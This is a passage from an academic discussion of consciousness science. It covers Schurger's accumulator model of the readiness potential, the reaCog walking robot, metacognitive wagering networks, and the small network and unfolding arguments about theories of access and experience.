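Their starting point was the *readiness potential*, a slow change in electrical potential on the scalp that begins a second or more before people move voluntarily. Hans Helmut Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered it in 1965. In the 1980s Benjamin Libet asked people to move whenever they liked and to report, using a fast clock, when they had first felt the urge. His results suggested that the brain activity leading to the movement began at least 300 milliseconds before the urge. Many people concluded that the brain decides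 before the person feels they are deciding.

Schurger and colleagues proposed that the slow change might reflect random fluctuations. They modelled the decision to move with one variable, $x$, which changes in small steps:

$$\Delta x = (I - kx)\,\Delta t + c\,\xi\sqrt{\Delta t}$$

The person moves when $x$ crosses a threshold. $I$ is a constant push towards moving, since participants know they are supposed to press the button at some point. The term $kx$ is a leak that drains more activity as $x$ rises. $\xi$ is a new random number at each step, $c$ sets the strength of this noise, and $\Delta t$ is a thousandth of a second.

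The best fit had $I = 0.11$, $k = 0.5$ and a threshold of 0.298, with $c$ fixed at 0.1. Without noise, $x$ would rise until the push and the leak cancelled out:

$$x = \frac{I}{k} = \frac{0.11}{0.5} = 0.22$$

This level is below the threshold, so without noise the person would never move. Noise makes $x$ fluctuate around this level, typically by about $c/\sqrt{2k} = 0.1$. The threshold is only 0.078 above it, so a fluctuation will soon carry $x$ across the threshold.

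To test the model, Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's task. Participants watched a dot that circled a clock face every three seconds. After the dot's first turn, they could press a button at any time, as spontaneously as possible. The team chose $I$, $k$ and the threshold to match how long people waited. With the same values, the model reproduced the shape of the readiness potential from 3 to 0.15 seconds before the press ($r^2 = 0.96$).

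The slow rise appears because researchers align many recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity before it. In the model, each recording ends with $x$ crossing the threshold, so on average $x$ rises just before. The average leaves out the times when $x$ rose almost as far but fell again, because no movement followed.

If brain activity drifts towards and away from the threshold all the time, the fastest responses to a signal should occur when the activity happens to be close already. A second experiment tested this prediction by playing clicks at random moments and having participants press the button as soon as they heard one. In 13 participants, the fastest third of responses followed a more negative potential than the slowest third, and the difference was there before the click. The participants could not have been preparing for the click, since they didn't know when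 it would come. They also said "coincidence" if a click came just as they were about to move, and the team left those trials out. Fast responses did not tend to come later in the trial, as they would have if readiness had simply built up over time.

On this account, the decision to move occurs when $x$ crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the press. Participants dated their urge to an average of 152 milliseconds before the press, so the long gap between decision and urge disappears. Schurger and colleagues do not explain how the urge arises, and they stress that their results show only that the readiness potential could reflect spontaneous activity. They also point out that crayfish show a similar build-up for one to two seconds before they start walking, so such a build-up is not a sign of anything unique to human volition.

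### Criticism of the accumulator

Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, object that nobody has measured the fluctuations directly. Schurger and colleagues inferred them from averages over many trials. A quite different model, the linear ballistic accumulator, fits similarly well. In this model, activity has a random starting point and rate of increase on each trial, and rises in a straight line until it reaches the threshold. The model also produces a realistic readiness potential and faster responses to clicks when activity is already high, but the time of the movement is fixed from the start of the trial. The data therefore don't show whether the decision comes early or late.

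Their other main objection concerns the constant push, which they call the "imperative". Many summaries of the model, including some by Schurger and his co-authors, describe the decision as driven by noise. Bogler and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials and added up each of the two inputs until $x$ crossed the threshold. On average, the push contributed 0.7 and the noise contributed zero. In many trials the noise delayed the movement. In addition, 52.7 per cent of the movements occurred within the first five seconds, while $x$ was on average still climbing. This does not fit the description of activity that first settles near the threshold and then crosses it because of a chance fluctuation.

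Both sides are partly right. At $x = 0.2$, the push and the leak together move $x$ by 0.00001 in one step, while the noise typically moves it by about 0.003, some 300 times as much. But the noise lowers $x$ as often as it raises it, so its effects largely cancel out, whereas the push always raises $x$. The noise explains why some trials last longer than others, but the push is most of the reason people move within a few seconds. When Bogler and colleagues removed the push and lowered the threshold, the model still produced a readiness potential of the right shape, but it no longer matched the waiting times.

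Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, replaced the model's noise with more realistic noise, in which successive values resemble one another. With the new parameters, though, the push alone takes $x$ to 0.1/0.6 = 0.167, above the threshold of 0.1256. Bogler and colleagues point out that this version would therefore reach the threshold without any noise.

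Other evidence suggests that some specific preparation does take place. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, had people wait for a visual target and let them skip the wait whenever they wanted. In another block, a signal told them when to skip. Brain activity varied less and less from trial to trial as a skip approached, and the decrease was greater when people had decided for themselves. The accumulator model could reproduce this only if its noise declined before a self-initiated action. The fluctuations may also not be specific to voluntary action. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* reviews findings that people also respond faster to a stimulus when their motor areas are more excitable. This fits Schurger and colleagues' view that self-initiated and stimulus-triggered movements share one mechanism,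 but a shared mechanism cannot explain what makes a movement voluntary.

### What the accumulator leaves out

The accumulator captures one part of Goschke's definition, because no external cue determines when the movement happens and so the present stimulus does not fix the action. However, the model contains no prediction of the movement's effects. The closest thing to a goal is $I$, the push that represents the participant's willingness to follow the experimenter's instructions. Bogler and colleagues suggest that one might reinterpret this push as the gradual build-up of an intention to move. If so, the intention is the steady part of the equation, and the noise affects only when the movement happens.

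Schurger and colleagues give the example of someone reading a newspaper with a cup of coffee nearby. A chance fluctuation may explain why she reaches for the cup now rather than half a second later, but not why she made coffee or put the cup within reach. They add that if she is both hungry and thirsty, a fluctuation might also determine whether she reaches for the coffee or a muffin. Noise would then influence both what she does and when, as it does in reaCog.

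*Nonstationary Stochastic Dynamics Underlie Spontaneous Transitions between Active and Inactive Behavioral States* presents a model with two valleys, one for activity and one for inactivity. Near the bottom of either valley, the model's variable behaves much like $x$, and the ridge between them acts as the threshold. If the valleys are treated as attractor states, noise can move a network from one to the other without any outside event.

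reaCog lacks this kind of spontaneity. The accumulator can start a movement unprompted but cannot foresee what the movement will do. reaCog can foresee the effects of a step, but it never considers a new one until something has gone wrong.

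## Reasoning, report and knowledge of one's own states

reaCog plans its unusual steps and then carries them out, which covers one item on Cleeremans's checklist for access consciousness. Cruse and Schilling concede that it does no symbolic reasoning, that its ability to report is only a sketch, and that it has no metacognition. Some of these gaps are more serious than others.

### Contents as premises

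A content serves as a premise when a system can combine it with other contents to reach conclusions that none of them supports alone. Suppose a woman hears that the bridge in her town is closed. If she is expecting a parcel from across the river, she concludes that it will be late, and if her son cycles to school over the bridge, that he should leave earlier. Nobody had to link bridges to parcels in advance, and she could draw many other conclusions from the same news.

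In reaCog, the signal that the left hind leg cannot lift always makes the robot stop and search in the same way. If that signal had been false several times before, a robot that could reason from this information might suspect a faulty sensor.

reaCog also keeps nothing from a failed simulation except that the module failed. Someone who understood why the first candidate failed in the deadlock would rule out every other step with the same defect. Suppose there are 12 possible steps, two of which would work, and the first test fails. Trying the other 11 in random order takes four more tests on average. If the robot could infer that six of them would fail for the same reason, it would need only two.

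Selecting a module is therefore different from drawing a conclusion. A backward step is neither true nor false, so it cannot be a premise. The simulation establishes that the hind leg can lift if the middle leg steps back, which could be a premise, but the network uses this result only to make the step.

Navinet comes a little closer to reasoning, because it can combine the agent's current position with different stored positions to get different directions. However, it can combine positions only by subtracting them, and the result can only steer the agent.

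### Abstract thought as simulated movement

Cruse and Schilling suggest that many problems, including abstract mathematical ones, may draw on the ability to solve motor problems. They cite George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez, who trace mathematical ideas to bodily experience, and Arthur Glenberg and Vittorio Gallese, who base language on the control of action. Addition, for example, resembles walking along a line. Four steps followed by three lead to the same place as seven, and a body model could compute this without moving the body.

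If this is right, a body model is a plausible starting point for abstract thought. But reasoning also requires applying the result to problems other than walking, such as working out that four adults and three children need seven chairs, and drawing general conclusions. A simulated walk can show that taking four steps and then three leads to the same place as taking three and then four, but no number of such walks proves that the order never matters. reaCog's simulations only show whether a step keeps the robot stable, so they produce nothing it could use for either purpose.

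In 2015 Cruse and Schilling made the more conventional suggestion that researchers might connect reaCog to existing methods of symbolic reasoning once it had words or similar symbols.

### Word modules

Words would come from a further proposed layer of modules called *word-nets*. Each word-net stores one word, which it can produce or recognise, and is connected in both directions to the motivation unit that gives the word its meaning. The word-net for "walk", for example, is connected to the motivation unit for walking. In a "Report" state, active motivation units excite their word-nets, a competition selects one, and the robot says that word. When the system is listening, a word it hears can activate the corresponding motivation unit. As Cruse and Schilling point out, this allows only one-word sentences.

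The design draws on work by Luc Steels on the *symbol grounding problem*, the question of how a symbol can have meaning for a system without depending entirely on other symbols. A dictionary doesn't help someone who knows none of its words. Steels and Tony Belpaeme had artificial agents play a guessing game in which one agent chose a colour sample from several and named it, and another guessed which one it meant. The agents adjusted their words and colour categories after each game, and over many games they developed a shared vocabulary.

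Steels's agents developed their own links between words and colours through use, whereas Cruse and Schilling would connect "walk" to the walking unit by hand. Cruse and Schilling leave open how a robot might learn such connections. For more complex language, they cite Srini Narayanan, who used a model of motor control to represent distinctions such as "is walking" versus "has walked".

### Does the robot report its state?

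If the robot says "walk" because its walking unit is active, the word carries information about the robot's state. This isn't enough to make the word a report in the sense that matters for access, since a car's warning light also carries information about the engine, and the car doesn't report anything in that sense.

A correct word is not enough to show access, since Block does not count a blindsight patient's correct guess of "vertical" as a sign of it. Psychologists treat ordinary reports as evidence of access because people can usually also use what they report in other ways. If the robot's motivation unit were connected directly to a word-net, this reason would no longer apply, because the robot could produce the word even if it could do nothing else with the information.

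It is also unclear whether "walk" would mean that the robot is walking or that its walking unit is active. The same word works more like a command when the robot hears it. In a tripod gait, swing and stance units are active at the same time, but the robot can say only one word at a time. Because the words belong to motivation units, a robot in a deadlock might name a movement but could not explain why it had stopped. To do so, it would need information from the problem detector to reach the language system as well as the search.

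Access does not require report, which Block considers the least important of his three conditions. If a chimpanzee sees where a keeper hides a banana, waits until a stronger rival has left and then fetches it, the chimpanzee is using the information flexibly without describing it. On Block's account, giving reaCog a vocabulary would therefore address only the least important condition it lacks, and it would still be unable to reason.

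### A network that observes another

Metacognition is a separate question, because a network can use information well without having information about how well it is doing. Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali (2007), in *Consciousness and metarepresentation*, illustrate this with a network that Geoffrey Hinton trained on the family trees of an English and an Italian family. Given "Maria" and "wife", for example, it had to produce "Roberto". Some of its internal units came to distinguish the two nationalities, although the input never specified them. The network could use this distinction only to complete family relationships. Andy Clark and Annette Karmiloff-Smith described such knowledge as being *in* the network but not *for* the network.

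Cleeremans and colleagues tried to change this by adding a second network that monitors the first. In one simulation, the first network learned to recognise the ten digits. It had 20 input units for the shape of a digit, 5 hidden units (units between input and output) and 10 output units. The second network received only the activations of the 5 hidden units and learned to reproduce the state of all 35 units in the first network. It had either 5 or 10 hidden units.

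The first network initially learned faster, but after 50 to 100 rounds of training the second had reduced its error by a larger fraction of its starting value. The second could reconstruct what the first had received and produced while the first was still making many mistakes. The comparison is loose because the two networks had different tasks, and 5 of the 35 values the second had to produce were copies of its own input.

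In another simulation, the second network had to bet on whether the first was right. The first network now had 7 input units, one for each bar of a digital display, along with 100 hidden units and 10 output units. The second had 100 hidden units connected to the first network's hidden units, and two output units, one for a high bet and one for a low bet. A good bet was a high one on a correct answer or a low one on a wrong answer.

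The second network's bets got worse for about 40 rounds, until they were no better than chance, and then improved. At the low point, the first network was right about half the time. The second network had mostly bet low until then, and later moved towards betting high. Cleeremans and colleagues suggest that around the low point it was searching the first network's hidden units for a way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

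There is a simpler explanation for the curve, which is that the second network could have learned only how often the first was right:

| First network's answers that are right | Good bets if it always bets low | Good bets if it always bets high |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% |

A network that switched from always betting low to always betting high would produce the same dip in the middle without evaluating any individual answer. The curve therefore doesn't show that the second network could distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

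### Betting without awareness

In *Know thyself*, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010) provided a stronger test by simulating experiments in which Navindra Persaud and colleagues asked people to bet on their own decisions. In one experiment, GY, a blindsight patient, had to locate stimuli and then bet on his answer. When the stimuli were faint and in his blind field, he was usually right but bet badly.

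In the simulation, the first network learned to reproduce its input, and a layer of *comparator units* subtracted its output from that input. For an input of (1, 0, 0) and an output of (0.9, 0.2, 0.1), the differences would be 0.1, −0.2 and −0.1. Small differences suggest that the first network has represented the input well. The second network learned to base its bets on these differences. Pasquali and colleagues trained 15 such pairs of networks and then added noise to the input to imitate faint stimuli.

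The first two columns of figures below come from their results, and the last two follow from the same data:

| | Right answers | Good bets | High bets after right answers | High bets after wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GY, faint stimuli | 74% | 32% | 16% | 23% |
| Networks, noisy input | 78.5% | 48.5% | 37% | 9% |
| GY, clear stimuli | 90% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Networks, clear input | 80% | 66% | 63% | 23% |

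With noisy input, the networks were about four times as likely to bet high after a right answer as after a wrong one, as the last two columns show. Pasquali and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the networks bet at chance, as one would expect without awareness. The networks' bets still depended on whether they were right, whereas GY's did not in any useful way. They made few good bets mainly because they were too cautious and often bet low on correct answers. The simulation therefore reproduces GY's poor betting but not his inability to tell when he was right.

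The second simulation tested whether a network could apply its betting skill to a new task. People in the original experiment memorised strings of letters that followed hidden rules and then judged whether new strings followed the same rules. Their judgements were better than chance, but they bet poorly until the experimenters explained the rules. Pasquali and colleagues first trained the second network to bet on random patterns. They then reset the first network, stopped further learning in the second and moved on to the letter strings.

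After short training on the strings, the first network was right 72 per cent of the time and 56 per cent of the second network's bets were good. The second network bet high after 51 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, so some of its skill carried over to new material. After longer training, 98 per cent of the answers were right and 65 per cent of the bets were good. Always betting high would have made 98 per cent of the bets good, so the second network bet poorly, but its bets did not simply follow the first network's success rate.

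The third simulation left out the comparator. The first network learned to choose among decks of cards with different payoffs. The second took input directly from the first network's hidden units and learned from whether each card won or lost. When the second network learned slowly, good betting lagged behind good choices, as it did in people. Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2009) pointed out in an earlier version of the work, *Metacognitive Networks and Measures of Consciousness*, that people could learn to bet well in this game without awareness, because each card shows them whether their bet was good. Good betting alone therefore does not prove metacognition.

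A network can also bet without a second network. It could bet high when its most active output unit is far above the next most active, say at 0.9 against 0.2, and low when the two are close, say at 0.55 and 0.5. Pasquali and colleagues argue that their design is more flexible because its bets depend on an assessment of the first network's error instead of the strength of the signal behind its answer. The transfer to letter strings gives this claim some support.

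### Knowledge without a self

Cleeremans and colleagues claim only a "limited form of metarepresentation" for their networks, in which the second network represents the first network's representations. Pasquali and colleagues state that none of their networks is conscious. Cruse and Schilling hesitate to call this metacognition because the system, like reaCog, has no representation of itself. They think a metacognitive system should be able to represent itself as one object among others, much as reaCog can represent its legs.

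The disagreement is partly about what "metacognition" means. Cruse and Schilling quote Hakwan Lau and David Rosenthal's definition, "cognition that is about another cognitive process". A bet on the first network's answer arguably meets this definition, which doesn't mention a self.

However, Pasquali and colleagues also set themselves a stricter standard. Following Zoltán Dienes and Josef Perner, they say that a system must represent itself as having a piece of knowledge, as well as representing that knowledge again at a higher level. They then treat this as representing how accurate the knowledge is, which the comparator does. But representing knowledge as accurate is different from representing it as one's own. If an engineer connected the comparator to the first network of another, identical machine, the second network would bet just as well, and nothing in it would indicate that the answers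 came from a different machine. By this stricter standard, Cruse and Schilling's objection is correct.

In 2015, Cruse and Schilling softened their view, writing that reaCog meets at least some basic requirements for metacognition because it uses its internal representations to control its behaviour. They also mentioned a version of Navinet that chooses between food sources based on the quality it has stored for each one. But the stored values describe food, and reaCog's body model represents a body, so neither is knowledge about a cognitive state. The wagering networks more plausibly have such knowledge.

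Cruse and Schilling also sketched how reaCog might represent itself and others. A single grasping module would represent either the robot's own action or a partner's, depending on which other units were active. This would give the network a simple way to tell its own actions from a partner's, which the wagering networks lack. Cruse and Schilling had not simulated it as part of the complete system.

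An easier addition would be a second network that estimates how reliable the body model's predictions are. In the deadlock simulation, the robot's right middle leg did not behave as the body model had predicted. Comparator units could measure such errors, and the second network could learn from them when a prediction is likely to be wrong. The robot might then take a smaller step when a prediction was doubtful. This would go beyond the wagering simulations, in which a bet never changes the answer it is placed on. The robot would still have no representation of itself, but it would use knowledge about its own reliability to decide what to do.

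### One property or several?

These networks have different subsets of the abilities that people usually have together. Dehaene, Lau and Kouider (2017), in *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?*, also separate two kinds of conscious computation, one that makes information globally available and one that monitors the system itself. The wagering networks monitor themselves a little but make almost no information globally available, since they use their knowledge of a digit or a letter string only to produce an answer and a bet. reaCog can use its stepping modules outside their normal context but does not monitor its own knowledge.

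This supports Block's view of access as a cluster, which a system can have in part, just as someone who reads French but cannot speak it has some command of the language.

The parts of the cluster have to concern the same content. If an engineer gave reaCog a word-net for "walk" and a second network that bets on digits, the robot would have planning, report and a form of metacognition. But it would plan with one piece of information, name another and bet on a third, and none of the three would be more accessible than before. By contrast, a chimpanzee that can reason and act on what it has seen has a large part of access, even though it cannot describe what it saw in words.

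The better test is therefore to take one piece of information and count the ways a system can use it. In reaCog, the information that the left hind leg cannot lift can stop the robot and guide a search, but it cannot serve as a premise, produce a word or affect how much the robot relies on its own predictions. These uses are a small part of access, and the robot cannot use the information freely in reasoning, as Block's later definition requires. By that definition, reaCog has one ingredient of access consciousness but not a weak form of it.

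## The small network argument

Networks much simpler than reaCog already meet the criteria of several theories of consciousness. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, saw this as a problem for the theories. They doubted that anyone would want to call two or seven neurons conscious, and concluded that the theories had left something out. Their argument runs as follows:

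1. A theory holds that some feature, such as recurrent connections, is sufficient for consciousness.
2. A network of a few neurons can have this feature.
3. That network is not conscious.
4. The feature is therefore not sufficient for consciousness.

They supported the second premise with a minimal network for each kind of theory:

| Proposed basis of consciousness | Minimal network | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
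| A loop between perception and action | A thermostat, with one neuron for the temperature and one that switches the heater | 2 |
| Recurrent processing | Two neurons connected to each other | 2 |
| Synchronous firing | Three interconnected neurons that fire together | 3 |
| Winner-take-all competition with resonance | Three competing neurons, three input neurons and one that controls vigilance | 7 |
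| Complexity | Three weakly linked groups of three neurons | 9 |

In the seven-neuron network, resonance means that the winner and its input neurons keep each other active. According to Herzog and colleagues, this is enough for learning and working memory.

The nine-neuron network is aimed at a proposal by Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman, who looked for a cluster of neurons that has only loose connections to the rest of the network and a rich repertoire of internal states. Weak links between the groups take care of the loose connections. To get many states, Herzog and colleagues describe each neuron by $p$ binary digits, which gives it $2^p$ possible states. The three neurons in a group settle one digit at a time by majority vote. The first vote takes 100 milliseconds and each later one takes half as long as the one before:

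$$100 + 50 + 25 + \dots + \frac{200}{2^p} = 200\left(1 - \frac{1}{2^p}\right) < 200$$

However many digits there are, the group settles on all of them within 200 milliseconds. But with ten digits, each neuron has 1,024 states and the last vote takes 0.2 milliseconds, less time than a nerve impulse. The network is small only because its neurons are complicated. The other examples in the table don't have this weakness.

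The argument applies only to theories that treat some feature as sufficient for consciousness. Stephen Grossberg, whose work inspired the seven-neuron network, proposed that all conscious states are resonant, but did not claim that all resonant states are conscious. Herzog and colleagues accept that recurrence, attention and complexity matter. For instance, a stimulus seems to take several hundred milliseconds to become conscious, and single neurons lose their charge much faster, so the brain needs loops to keep the signal going. They call such features "trivially necessary" and ask what else consciousness requires.

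### A workspace with two outer neurons

In *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) used the small network argument as one of four tests of 13 theories. Their example for global workspace theory is a network of two outer neurons connected to a small recurrent workspace. One outer neuron responds to light and the other to sound. They compete, and if light wins, the workspace keeps the light signal active and sends it back to both. The network therefore has competition, a sustained signal and broadcast to both outer neurons. Doerig and colleagues add that even the immune system arguably has a workspace structure.

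Another of their tests is whether a theory can identify conscious systems other than awake humans. It can be hard for a theory to pass both tests. According to higher-order thought theory, a mental state is conscious if the system also represents itself as being in that state. If this requires only that one stage of processing represents another, then any two-stage program qualifies, and the betting networks described earlier come close. If it requires humanlike thought, the theory can't be used to judge whether an octopus or a robot is conscious. Doerig and colleagues suspect that several theories cannot avoid both problems.

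### The same observation, used the other way

Cruse and Schilling lean towards the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that consciousness comes in degrees and may occur to a small degree in simple animals. In support, they cite work by Herzog and colleagues, among others, as evidence that small networks may have "interesting cognitive properties". Schilling and Cruse later presented reaCog as a counterexample to the common claim that a nervous system has to be large to be cognitive.

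Both sides could accept that if a criterion is sufficient for consciousness, a tiny network that meets it is conscious. Herzog and colleagues are confident that the network is not conscious, so they reject the criterion. Cruse and Schilling provisionally accept the criteria they find in the literature, so they attribute the corresponding properties to the network.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different properties. Herzog and colleagues want to explain why people are sometimes conscious of a stimulus and sometimes not. They accept that simple systems can have cognitive abilities, since a basic calculator is better than most people at finding the square root of 2 and presumably isn't conscious. reaCog could therefore plan its steps, as Cruse and Schilling claim, without being conscious in the sense that interests Herzog and colleagues. But the calculator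 example counts against inferring that a network has a property of consciousness just because it has a cognitive ability. Cruse and Schilling need a further reason to attribute such a property to reaCog, and they rely on Block's notion of access to provide it.

### Accepting a little consciousness

Some theorists reject the premise that the tiny network is not conscious. Victor Lamme, who proposed that recurrent processing is the basis of consciousness, allows that small networks may be slightly conscious. Under integrated information theory, very simple systems can also be conscious.

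Albantakis defends this reply in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*. A toy model is a simplified system that keeps only the features a theory treats as essential. Physicists study magnets with one called the Ising model, a grid of points that are each either "up" or "down" and affect only their neighbours. The model leaves out almost everything about real iron, but it reproduces the sudden loss of magnetism at a critical temperature.

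Albantakis argues that any complete theory of consciousness must imply that some simplest system is conscious, and that theorists should not add a requirement just to exclude a system they find embarrassing. Toy models are useful because they show what a theory's supporters must accept. She concedes that the main limitation of these models is that researchers cannot check whether a theory is right about two neurons, since they can test it only on healthy adults who can report their experiences.

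If no observation could show that the two neurons are conscious, it is hard to see how one could show that they are not. The premise that they lack consciousness therefore rests on a very common intuition, which people formed without evidence about such systems.

If small networks can be conscious, however, it is unclear how many consciousnesses a larger network contains. Herzog and colleagues ask what would happen if someone connected two conscious networks of three neurons each. The result could be one consciousness or two, or new combinations of neurons could each have their own. Doerig and colleagues call the same problem at a larger scale the *large network argument*. If fewer than ten neurons can be conscious, a human brain may contain billions of conscious parts, and a theory has to explain why a person seems to have only one stream of experience.

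### Adding size or complexity

John G. Taylor, one of the theorists whose work Herzog and colleagues had used as an example, wrote a commentary on their paper in the same year. He calls the criterion "interesting" and its result "disturbing" in the commentary's opening, which is quoted in a blog post, *The Small Network Argument* (2009). As he states the criterion, a model of consciousness is suspect if it works with only about 10 to 100 neurons. The 17-unit agent that catches falling objects and the 35-unit network that recognises digits would both be suspect by that standard if anyone offered them as models of consciousness.

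According to Doerig and colleagues, Taylor replied that full consciousness occurs only in networks with many neurons. Herzog and colleagues had already considered a chain of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its left and right neighbours, and saw no reason why it should produce consciousness better than a chain of three. Doerig and colleagues add that a million neurons that all do the same thing behave like one neuron.

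These examples show that size alone is not sufficient, but a theorist could still require both a workspace and a large number of neurons. The required number seems arbitrary, though. If the minimum is 10,000 neurons, the theorist has to explain what changes when a network of 9,999 gains one more.

Complexity is also hard to use as a limit, because small networks can behave in complex ways. Three neurons, each described by one nonlinear equation, can settle into a steady state, oscillate or behave chaotically. Herzog and colleagues point out that adding attention takes only one extra input from a second group of cells, and this group can be very small. In the earlier example of the red and green cups, an extra input of 0.1 was enough to decide the competition.

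A size limit is more convincing when it follows from a theory than when it is added to exclude small networks. McFadden (2023), in *Consciousness: Matter or EMF?*, objects to added conditions as "curve-fitting", but his own theory implies a size limit. He thinks that consciousness resides in the brain's electromagnetic field and that people can report only what affects their neurons through this field. To affect a neuron, the field has to change by about 2 to 4 millivolts per millimetre, which takes thousands or millions of neurons firing together. Small networks have too few neurons to do this. The limit is only as credible as the theory, which is controversial.

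### What counts as a workspace

Defenders of workspace theory can also deny that two outer neurons and a few others amount to a global workspace. Requiring more neurons need not be arbitrary. Two people swapping stamps are not a stock exchange, because a stock exchange exists to bring many buyers and sellers together.

The number of connections gives this reply some precision. As explained earlier, a workspace saves connections only if there are enough modules to link. With two modules it takes four lines instead of two, so it makes the network more complicated. It first saves connections with four modules:

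$$4 \times 3 = 12 \quad \text{direct lines, against} \quad 2 \times 4 = 8$$

A theorist who says that a workspace must do the job of a workspace can therefore exclude the network with two outer neurons. But this reasoning sets the minimum at four modules, and most people would be just as reluctant to call a network with four outer neurons conscious. The theorist has to say more about what the modules must be able to do. The published workspace indicators mentioned earlier begin to do this, since they include separate specialised modules and the ability to query them in succession.

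### When access becomes trivial

The small network argument affects claims about access consciousness differently from claims about experience. We can judge whether two neurons have access from what access is and what the neurons do, while whether they have experiences is a matter of intuition. If a tiny network meets a correct definition of access, then it has access, and this involves no contradiction.

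The large network argument is also less of a problem, because access is always relative to a system. One of reaCog's leg controllers can use information that the rest of the robot cannot, just as a sales department may know something that the rest of the firm does not. There is therefore no need to explain how the access of the parts merges into one.

The notion of access consciousness risks applying to almost everything. A thermostat's cold signal could turn on a heater, light a lamp and ring a bell. If access means only that information is available to several processes, this thermostat has it. Calling the signal access-conscious would then add nothing to a description of the wiring.

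Block faced this problem with the slug, and he responded by requiring that information be available for free use in reasoning and "rational" control of action. This requirement also explains why a blindsight patient's correct guesses do not count as access. Handling a case it was not designed for makes the requirement less arbitrary, although it looks like the kind of added condition that critics of consciousness theories complain about.

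The thermostat's cold signal always has the same three effects, each of which an engineer wired in. A non-trivial threshold for access should therefore require a system to be able to use information in ways that nobody wired in. An experimenter could test this on a household robot that can detect ten facts, such as a wet floor or a locked door, and do ten tasks, such as choosing a route or deciding whether to call for help. The experimenter could train the robot on 80 of the 100 combinations of a fact and a task, then test it on the other 20. For example, the experimenter might train the robot to avoid wet floors when choosing a route, then test whether it considers them when deciding whether to call for help.

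A robot with a separate learned connection for each combination will fail the 20 new ones, while a robot that represents every fact in a form all ten tasks can use might pass. A harder test would require the robot to use two facts together, such as that the floor is wet and that someone is walking towards the robot. Ten facts form 45 pairs, which makes 450 combinations with the ten tasks. The number grows quickly as the experimenter adds facts, so preparing the robot for each case separately soon becomes impractical.

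This threshold implies a minimum size, although it is not defined as a number of neurons. The network needs enough units to distinguish the facts, represent the current task and combine the facts with the task.

reaCog would pass only a small part of such a test. Its search can put movements to new uses, but the network can do little with its information beyond starting and directing that search.

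### Unfolding a network

The household test assumes that behaviour is good evidence of access. This raises the question of whether two systems that always behave the same way must have the same access, even if they work differently inside.

In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) used such pairs of systems to argue against theories that identify consciousness with a pattern of connections, such as loops. Their argument starts from a mathematical result about *feedforward* networks, which have no loops, so signals travel in one direction only. With enough units, such a network can approximate the input and output of any recurrent network as closely as one likes.

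The three-unit winner-take-all network from the beginning shows how this can work. It started at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 and took four steps to settle on A as the winner. *Unfolding* it means making one copy of the three units for the starting values and one for each step, then connecting each copy to the next with the same weights of 1.5 and −0.5. The new network has 15 units and no loops, and it gives the same answer.

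The number of copies limits how many steps the unfolded network can run. In the recurrent network, the gap between the two leading units doubles at each step. If A starts at 0.501, B at 0.5 and C at 0, the gap after four steps is still only 0.016, so the 15-unit unfolded network ends without a clear winner. The recurrent network settles after ten steps and then keeps the result for as long as necessary. An unfolded network would need 33 units to settle from the same starting values.

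Doerig and colleagues build their argument on four premises:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, which it ultimately checks against what people report.
2. For every recurrent system, there is a possible feedforward system with the same inputs and outputs.
3. No experiment can tell the two apart without looking inside them.
4. Looking inside does not settle which one is conscious, because how the brain produces consciousness is the very thing researchers want to find out.

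Suppose a surgeon replaced the recurrent parts of a patient's brain that process sound with a feedforward implant that sent exactly the same signals to the rest of the brain. The patient would still say that she enjoyed the sound of rain, and she would do just as well in every hearing experiment. If she still hears consciously, consciousness of sound does not require recurrent connections in those parts. If she doesn't, no experiment could reveal the loss. Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories that base consciousness on recurrent connections are either false or outside science.

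Mallatt (2021), in *A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, replies that feedforward networks are so much larger, use so much more energy and break down so much more easily that natural selection would never produce a brain made of them. He writes that the argument leaves this out, but Doerig and colleagues had discussed the brain's limited space and energy and conceded that feedforward versions are usually impractical. Efficiency explains why brains have loops but does not show that experience depends on them.

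Other critics reject the fourth premise and hold that researchers may use measurements of brain activity to test a theory. Albantakis objects that the argument leaves out a healthy adult's own experience, which confirms the adult's reports and would be missing in an unconscious replacement. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) reply in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that if experience could change or vanish without affecting anything a person says, nobody could trust what people say about it.

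### Behaviour or inner structure

The unfolding argument has less force against access consciousness because its fourth premise does not hold in that case. Whether a system has access consciousness depends on how it uses information internally, so researchers can find out by looking inside it, without first explaining how brains produce experience.

Access doesn't depend on loops. Doerig and colleagues describe a feedforward workspace in which two sensory networks send their results into a chain of layers. Each layer copies its content to the next, which keeps the content available over time. Many other networks can read it from any layer, so it is broadcast as widely as in a recurrent workspace. They use this example to show that their argument does not undermine workspace theory, as long as the theory is about broadcasting rather than loops.

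However, the mathematical result guarantees only that a feedforward network with the same inputs and outputs exists, not that it broadcasts anything. Doerig and colleagues had to design their network so that the content remained available to several users.

An extreme case is a lookup table, which lists every possible series of inputs along with the right response. For a robot with ten on-off sensors and only 20 moments to remember, the table would need

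$$2^{10 \times 20} = 2^{200} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{60}$$

entries. Nobody could build it, but it would make the robot behave exactly like one that used its information flexibly. Albantakis notes that some authors would even count a table like this as a global workspace, and asks what behaviour could show that they were right.

Behaviour alone could not show access in Block's sense. His definition requires a representation that is ready for use in reasoning and action, and the lookup table contains none. An engineer could show this by changing one entry, which would alter only one response to one series of inputs. In reaCog, by contrast, silencing the signal indicating that the left hind leg cannot lift would prevent the stop, the search and the simulation that normally follow, whatever series of inputs had led to that posture.

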